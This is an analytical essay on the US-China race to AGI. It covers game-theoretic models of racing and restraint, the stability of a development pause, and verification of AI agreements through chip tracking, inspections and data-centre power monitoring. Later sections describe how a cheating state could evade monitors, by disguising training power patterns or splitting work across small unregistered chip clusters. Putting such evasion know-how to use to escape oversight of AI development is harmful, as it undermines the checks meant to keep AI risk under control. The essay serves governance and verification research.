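How far an official should trust Beijing depends on the value of winning and the harm a hasty race would do. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled these two quantities for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. That country gets A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting AGI that its rival developed. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared danger.

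Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. A country that goes slowly against a fast rival is first with probability x, which is below one half. The four payoffs are therefore

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

The difference T − R equals g − c, where g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the gain from racing. If g exceeds c, T exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c exceeds g, R is the best payoff and the game is a coordination game of the stag-hunt type.

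Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, an increase of 20 percentage points. The gap between A and B is 60, so g = 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Shared danger | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | 77 | 70 | 65 | 53 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 20 | 62 | 70 | 50 | 38 | Stag hunt |

In both rows, a country whose rival accelerates scores 12 more by accelerating too (P) than by going slowly (S). Both countries bear the danger c either way, so going slowly gives up g without reducing c. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium however large the danger is.

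In the stag hunt formula, P − S is g and R − T is c − g, so a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least g/c. With g = 12 and c = 20, this threshold is 0.6. Abraham and colleagues do not give the threshold, but it follows from their payoff table.

### What has to be compared with what

In this model, the game is a stag hunt if the danger exceeds g, the part of the gap between first and second place that accelerating can win. People who want to race usually talk about the whole gap, A − B. Since x cannot fall below zero, g is never more than half of that. If accelerating moved the odds only from 50% to 55%, g would be 3, and the game would be a stag hunt even with c = 5.

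Suppose acceleration raises the probability of a catastrophe by r, and a catastrophe would be k times as bad for a country as coming second instead of first. Then c is rk(A − B), and it exceeds g when r is above (0.5 − x)/k. With x still at 0.3, c exceeds g if acceleration adds more than 20 percentage points of risk when a catastrophe is only as bad as coming second (k = 1), more than five points when it is four times as bad, and more than one point when it is twenty times as bad.

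Only the risk that haste adds counts here. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster however carefully it is built would set c to zero, because in this model somebody always builds it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, instead defines restraint as nobody building superintelligence at all, so the whole risk counts. The game then becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is, both compared with a world in which nobody builds it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

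A commenter on the post points out that W may be larger for a leader than for a country, because an ageing ruler who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry, whatever the odds for everyone else. The author replies that most government leaders don't think about life extension yet, though heads of AI companies might.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that one hasty country is as dangerous as two, and they list this among the things that later models could change. Suppose instead that one racer lowers each country's payoff by 5 and two racers lower it by 20. T, R and S stay at 77, 70 and 53, but P drops to 50, which makes the game chicken. A convincing promise of restraint would then encourage the rival to speed up. A government therefore needs to know how much danger the second racer adds, as well as whether a race is dangerous.

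### When AGI ends the game

Countries can change course as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round, each country collects an interim return from ordinary AI products, and the game continues. If AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs above and the game ends. Suppose both go slowly until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

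If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the comparison is short. A country that accelerates gets the extra g only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond, and the chance of that is 1 − p. In exchange it takes on c for certain, because AGI will now arrive during a race whenever it comes. Restraint therefore holds when

c > (1 − p)g

With c = 5 and g = 12, p must exceed 7/12, or about 0.58. Restraint fails in a single round with these numbers because the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat of a permanent race can sustain it over repeated rounds. Since the average wait for AGI is 1/(1 − p) rounds, the condition on p means that this wait must be longer than g/c rounds.

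| Shared danger (with g = 12) | p must exceed | Average wait for AGI must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.92 | 12 rounds |
| c = 5 | 0.58 | 2.4 rounds |
| c = 10 | 0.17 | 1.2 rounds |
| c = 20 | Any p will do | No minimum |

A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. If that takes a year, restraint with c = 5 holds only while AGI is more than about two years and five months away. If it takes a month, restraint can last until AGI is about ten weeks away.

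Repetition also helps when the two governments disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington puts c at 5 and Beijing puts it at 20. In a single round Washington would race, so Beijing would too. When they play repeatedly, Beijing is willing to hold back at any p and Washington is willing if p is above 0.58, so a government that is sceptical of the danger can still have a reason to keep its word. The more sceptical it is, the earlier it would stop holding back. At c = 1, Washington would stop once AGI was twelve rounds away.

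The model keeps p constant, which favors restraint. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that AGI may become more likely in each round as knowledge accumulates. If both governments with c = 5 knew that p would drop below 0.58 in 2029, that year would work like a known last round. Each would expect the other to abandon restraint then, so neither would have a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year.

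Interim returns can instead make restraint easier to sustain. If each country earns 3 more per round from mutual restraint than from a mutual race, perhaps because they keep trading, and a cheater still gets that benefit in the round when it cheats, then p = 0.5 is enough to sustain restraint. When AGI is very distant, almost any steady advantage of this kind is enough, because it adds up over many rounds.

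### A rival that is behind

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard. Each learns more about a technology over time, and in every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A side's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. The term e, called enmity, corresponds to A − B in the RAND model. It is always below 1, so each side would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

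A simplified version shows why the laggard may take risks. Suppose winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1. The laggard is sure to lose if it waits, while deploying now gives it a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Waiting is therefore worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, so the laggard gambles if e is above one third. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2%, with the same risk of disaster, it gambles only if e is above 0.83.

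In the full model, the laggard likewise waits if hostility is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and catching up then raises the danger. If the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up lowers the danger, because the laggard can then compete with a version of the technology it understands. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner far enough behind to need a short cut but close enough for it to work. The leader may also deploy early, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

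A larger American lead may therefore not always be safer. It may reduce the danger if China has no realistic chance of winning, but increase it if China is desperate and still able to compete. In this model, greater hostility never makes the race safer, whatever the size of the lead. For example, Russia might neglect safety to match a new American weapon, but Britain, a US ally, probably wouldn't.

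Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their worked cases, where e is 0.3, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. At slightly higher risk, the laggard holds back, and above about 20% the leader does too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy recklessly again. Further reductions do lower the overall danger. Very hostile states are less likely to respond this way, because they would probably have deployed the risky version anyway.

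These results depend on the players having something to gain by waiting. The basic model includes a final stage of knowledge at which the technology always works and never causes a disaster, though the results are much the same without this stage. The model also assumes that the players settle on the safest equilibrium available, so it describes the dangers in a fairly good case.

Some experimental evidence about laggards comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

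The two researchers had planned to test whether players took more care at 90% than at 60%, and found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round did predict an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. That result is fragile because it is statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and because the researchers looked for it only after their planned tests had failed. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas a hasty government also endangers its rival. Still, if governments behave at all like these players, raising c will change their choices less than the RAND model predicts, and seeing the rival speed up will change them more.

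### What each side knows about the other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that, in their model, two rivals are less safe if they know how far each has got. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, is again how much worse it is for a team to lose than to win.

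With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

When both capabilities are public, the leading team can calculate the highest safety level at which it would still win, which is its lead divided by e. A team with a lead of 0.2 and e = 1 would choose a safety level of 20% and run an 80% risk of disaster. A team that knows neither capability has to choose for the average case, where reducing safety often adds risk without changing who wins.

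In the right-hand column, where hostility is lower and capability matters less, teams are safer knowing everything than knowing only about themselves, so publicity is not always the worst case. The zeros lie right at a boundary, and halving μ in either column raises the risk for ignorant teams from 0% to 50%.

The argument that publicity is dangerous rests mainly on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead modelled a contest in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. With public information, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. The first effect is larger unless small leads nearly decide the race, so public information is usually safer than private information.

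Their example of dangerous ignorance is the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. China and the United States are close together in AI, and many Americans believe a small lead could be decisive. Telling each side exactly where the other stands could make both less careful if that belief is right, but would probably help if it is wrong.

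### Racing against safety research

All of these models have a finish line, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not. Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace, v. This pace is measured as a share of the fastest speed at which a company can develop AI. A company creates no risk while it keeps level with safety research, but if it gets ahead, it exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their profits.

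A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, both do better by racing, and restraint cannot last. If a rival is certain to race, a company that slows down loses (1 − v)α in growth, so it slows down only when the hazard is higher than that loss. Between the two thresholds, both racing and restraint are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

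With invented values of 10% a year for α, 6% a year for β and one half for v, the thresholds are yearly hazards of 2% and 5%. The distance between them is (1 − v)β, so it depends on how much each company suffers from the other's progress. If β were zero, the thresholds would coincide, and neither company would need to know what the other was going to do. When the hazard grows as companies get further ahead of safety research, the thresholds apply to a kind of average over the whole race.

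Faster safety research makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where it raises the speed at which a company can advance without danger. Raising v to 0.8 lowers the thresholds to 0.8% and 2%, because companies that wait for safety research give up less growth. Stafford and colleagues find that better safety can encourage recklessness, because in their model it makes the most powerful version less dangerous to deploy. Research that makes that version less dangerous without raising the safe speed could leave two rivals more willing to race.

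The size of the prize matters mainly because responses take time. When the hazard is at or below the upper threshold and each company can immediately see what the other does, the threat of a permanent race can sustain restraint whenever mutual restraint is better than mutual racing. The repeated RAND game gives a similar result. If rounds are very short, p is close to 1, so c > (1 − p)g requires little more than some shared danger.

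The same economists had reached a bleaker result that July in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). They assume that a company that stops cannot start again, and that each company suspects its rival may be of a type that never stops. They focus on a case where the danger is already high enough that each would stop if the other did. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster, and only high trust makes an endless race unlikely. Two sensible companies may therefore race until disaster even when the prize is smaller than the danger.

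Both models describe companies, and a government might weigh the stakes differently. It might value its citizens' lives above any profit, which would favour restraint. It might also fear conquest more than a company fears bankruptcy, which would favour racing.

### How large is the prize?

The United States has led China in AI, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The two findings are compatible because a small difference in scores can take months to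 close.

Open-weight models are also close behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Either way, a country that came second would not have to wait long for a model similar to the winner's. It could also copy the winner's model through distillation. Abraham and colleagues note that if following were easy enough, B could exceed A, and then neither country would want to hurry.

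These are leads in released models only. More importantly, even a short lead can bring a large prize. Suppose AGI yields its benefits evenly over ten years and the second country gets it seven months after the first. If nothing irreversible happens in those months, the second country misses 7 of 120 months of benefits. With A at 100 and x at 0.3, B is then about 94 and g is only 1.2. If the first country can use the same seven months to disarm its rival or shut it out for good, B is close to zero and g is about 20.

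The record since 2023 fits the smaller figure. The United States has led throughout without gaining anything like dominance over China. But nobody claims that the models of 2023 to 2025 could have given it dominance, and Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sharp break from existing AI. The case for a large prize therefore rests mostly on arguments about future AI. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a lead could widen instead of closing. Even then, if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as James Fearon expects, B stays well above zero because the second country can still defend itself.

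The two governments seem to value the prize differently. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, while China's published plans treat AI more as a source of growth, which implies a smaller gap between coming first and coming second. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States is more interested in developing frontier models and China in spreading them through its economy. Their model combines the benefits of development and adoption in A and B, so it cannot represent two countries competing for different prizes.

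### How large is the danger?

No one has measured c, so the nearest thing to evidence is what well-informed people believe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. His answer implies that R is higher than T, as in a stag hunt. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer such a pause, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

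Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, according to the LessWrong post. Sam Altman calls it "not zero", and Hassabis thinks it is probably not negligible. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development. These statements are better evidence about the total risk than about c, the part that haste adds. People also give up little by saying they would pause if everybody else did.

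The claim that haste increases danger rests mainly on reasoning, such as the argument that a race leaves less time for safety research. Rendall and colleagues add that a race also encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues expect the two governments to stop racing and cooperate only if they come to share the view that the danger exceeds the prize. A race may therefore make it harder for them to reach that shared view.

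At present they do not share that view. Trump has dismissed the warnings. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, according to the LessWrong post, which adds that it is hard for an outsider to know what to make of this. The remark does not show that Beijing would give up an advantage to reduce the risk.

Even if the two governments agreed about c, they might be unable to remove all of it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and they warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Most of those projects had no chance of competing with the leading companies, but any danger they create still changes the payoffs. Suppose c is 20 and other developers would impose 8 of it whatever Washington and Beijing did. Mutual restraint is then worth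 62 instead of 70. A country also gets 62 by racing alone, so if other developers imposed more than 8 of the 20, the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Competition inside each country has a similar effect. The RAND model assumes that governments decide how fast their companies go. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the companies themselves and finds that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competitors is below a critical level. With more competitors than that, companies still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. American companies might therefore keep racing one another after Washington had concluded that the danger was larger than the prize, and Beijing would have no reason to slow down until Washington could make them stop.

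## Can cheating be detected in time?

A government that has slowed its own companies still has to find out whether its rival has done the same. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to hold back and one of them considers cheating. If nobody notices, it gains T − R, the difference between racing alone and mutual restraint. If the other notices and races too, it loses R − P. When the chance of detection is d, cheating does not pay if

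d(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

The chance of detection times the penalty has to be at least as large as the chance of escape times the gain. Solving for d gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

which is also the threshold for δ in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With T, R and P at 4, 3 and 2, the gain and the penalty are both 1, so inspectors have to catch a cheater at least half the time. If sanctions raised the penalty to 4, a one-in-five chance would be enough. Without sanctions, a wonder weapon that raised T to 10 would push the threshold to seven in eight, as it did for δ.

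Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret programme, and the cheater needs 12 months to gain that advantage. The inspectors have a 72% chance of finding the programme within the year. But if the other government needs four months to agree on the evidence and restart its own programme, only the first eight months count, and the chance falls to 57%. If the cheater needs only six months, just the first two count, and the chance is 19%, far below the 50% that deterrence requires.

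Sceptics of arms control expect the response to cheating to be slow. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them, because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, better sensors alone would not ensure a timely response.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how the time to respond changes during a pause. This calculation can be used to test proposals such as Plan A, from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

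In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods from the leading country. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share f of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops, then

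catch-up time = ln(1 + fG/a)/f

When diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at that moment, catching up takes twice the original lead. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81% and catching up takes 12 months. The six-month and 12-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and nobody has measured either.

Suppose both countries pause model development but continue safety research and keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years faces the same gap as on the first day but has four times the research capacity, so it needs 5.74 months to close the gap instead of 12.

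Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one races and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

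The inspection threshold is then (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. If inspectors would detect a cheater at an average rate of m times a month, and there are w months to respond, they detect the cheating in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). This probability reaches 32% when m = 0.383/w, so halving the time to respond doubles the detection rate needed for deterrence.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, its gain from restraint over a race. The highest rate either will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, deterrence works only if there are at least 6.89 months to respond, and the follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months.

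| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0 for each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than accept the burden of enough monitoring. The gap between their AI models is still the same as when the pause began, so nothing visible has changed.

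The date depends heavily on a few assumptions.

| Change to the main case | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

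(The 31.8 is where the model stops applying. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after that point it ends before a cheater could catch up.)

Gan's follower is probably weaker than China, because its own research is worth only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which is more than 5% of the world total and a higher percentage of the American total. When Gan gives the follower research worth about 7% of the leader's compute, the agreement lasts only until month 8. Two countries with equally capable models have even less time, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement between them works only if a small lead is not decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but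 if it is six months, the agreement never holds.

The threat to restart must also be believable. A country that discovers cheating will restart only if its payoff from racing too (P) is larger than its payoff from staying paused while the other side races (S). Gan's simulated race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and with that risk included in the payoffs, the leader would rather stay paused. As in the game of chicken, the cheater can count on the other side to give way. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement therefore holds only from then until month 10.4.

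Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also leaves out false alarms and assumes that a country cannot stop cheating once it starts. Deterrence in this sense is weak protection, because a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Gan treats the moment the follower overtakes the frozen leader as decisive, although in the same simulation a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first.

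A treaty could change the assumption that compute keeps growing. If both countries stopped installing chips, research capacity would stop growing and the catch-up time would stop shrinking. A pause in AI development that lets data centres keep expanding is therefore much less stable than one that also limits chips.

### What inspectors learn

In Gan's model, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the more important drawback is usually military, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

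In one model, a state might arm in secret while another state monitors it. A deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If spies and satellites are enough, the two states can make a "closed" deal with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open" deal with inspectors, which is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

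Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond any cheating, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the watching state is no worse off than if there had been no deal and its rival had armed openly. Gan reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because, in Gan's model, monitoring is expensive and imperfect, and the country that discovers cheating has stopped its own programme and may need time to restart it.

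Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three settings whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. His fear that inspections would endanger him was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

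Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had, and France might then have stopped believing British promises to defend it.

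Two Cold War arms agreements followed changes in how compliance could be verified. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials later decided they could not accept on their own soil either. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type and little else. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

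Coe and Vaynman chose these case studies for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often inspections were the main obstacle. The last case also suggests that the danger is partly a matter of opinion, since Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

For AI, the danger would be considerable, because a visitor to a data centre might try to steal the models it holds, and a register of data centres could be used as a list of targets for the sabotage that MAIM threatens. An approach like the Cold War sensor's might reduce this danger. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which the two sides would install narrow-purpose checking hardware in data centres. They would send its data to a separate data centre that both had verified, which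 would run the checks without revealing the underlying information. Someone still has to develop and install this equipment, and both governments have to trust it.

### Where AI fits

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes SALT I more to the separation of Soviet nuclear missiles from space rockets than to better satellites. In 1964 both used the same boosters and launch sites, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not.

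Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control depends on how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which they call integration. Uses that are hard to distinguish require closer inspection, but high integration makes inspection more dangerous because inspectors see so much else. They coded 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

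| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (2 cases): long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often manage without them or restrict them (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Cheating is hard to spot, but states can accept close inspection (6 cases): nuclear technology, chemical weapons | "Dead zone" (5 cases): cyber weapons, drones, later satellites |

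In the dead zone, states need intrusive inspections, but allowing them is too risky. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. By then satellites were so important to both armed forces that neither side could let the other inspect them closely. The only agreement on a dead-zone technology is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

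Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But states accept international inspectors at these plants because a tour of one reveals little about tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. It does badly on all four of their tests of distinguishability: physical appearance, how developers build it, where they deploy it, and how quickly it can change from civilian to military use. It is also spreading through both armies and economies, because a trained model is easy to copy. But AI was not one of the 24 technologies, so their prediction rests on a pattern with only five cases in the relevant group. According to New Books Network's summary of the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty from new leaders or social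 unrest can also make agreements possible.

AI's place in the table also depends on what a treaty would limit. "Military AI" belongs in the dead zone. The largest training runs are closer to nuclear technology because they need rare and expensive equipment at a small number of sites, but they don't quite fit that category because the same data centres also serve ordinary customers and sometimes armed forces. Designers could make AI easier to monitor, much as silos did for missiles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work suggests chips that can run models but not train them.

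How easily outsiders can judge a technology also depends on the country that has it. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that this is harder when private companies answer to the state and when civilian and military industries depend on each other. On this account, the same data centre looks more threatening if its owner could not refuse a request from the army.

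Kot traces American export controls since the 1990s. For years, Washington approved sales to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Beijing drew companies into its national security plans, American officials found it harder to tell civilian customers from military ones. They moved from controls on particular users to country-wide restrictions, the main example being the October 2022 chip controls. China's policy of combining civilian and military strengths thus contributed to the controls that Beijing now calls containment.

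The thesis is better evidence of how American officials saw China than of what Chinese companies were doing. Officials who wanted to slow China's economy would also have had reason to stress its military links. Kot quotes an analyst who thought the economic damage was out of proportion to the stated military concern. Kot also acknowledges the limits of a single case and warns against a simple contrast between an American free market and Chinese state capitalism. Beijing could apply the same tests to American AI companies that work for the Pentagon.

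### What inspectors could check now

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates the questions of where an exported chip is, who is using it, and what it is computing. A treaty would raise the same questions, which get harder to answer in that order.

New chips are the easiest to track. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip and track it to a registered data centre.

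Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres has located only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Both governments would have to declare the chips they had, and inspectors would have to search for undeclared ones.

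Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so finding large sites would take little help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. They cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which is a manageable number to visit. They say physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access.

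Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use to learn what its chips are doing. A large training run alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so its power use rises and falls in a rhythm that answering customers' questions does not produce. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control. The meter detected at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best disguise tested, a full day of readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, that disguise also nearly doubled or more than tripled the compute needed for the same result.

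These results come from simulated power data, and other computing work with a similar power pattern can trigger a false alarm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors who tested 500 data centres every day would get about 180 false alarms a year. Each could look like cheating, so inspectors would need the right to visit and check.

Governments have been slow to use their right to demand special inspections. Uppsala University (2026) notes that they have historically not done so when a great power backed the suspected violator. In a US-China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power. Uppsala proposes letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would speed up the response, but every false alarm would also lead to an inspection.

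The Oxford Martin School concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres within a few years. If the technical checks prove too weak, a cruder option is to require data centres to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than they can confirm what it is computing.

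### What they would probably miss

MIRI warns that inspecting large sites gives a cheater a reason to use small ones. Developers can divide training among many groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would exempt groups of up to about 16 H100 chips from registration. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether American electricity records could reveal sites that small.

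With cooling, 16 chips use about 26 kilowatts, roughly what 20 American homes use. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but very few use power as steadily day and night as AI training does. A group of chips with its own meter would therefore stand out. There is a precedent in British Columbia, where the electricity company compared readings from different parts of its grid to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. By Parshall's estimate, their sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and the company cut the theft by more than 80%.

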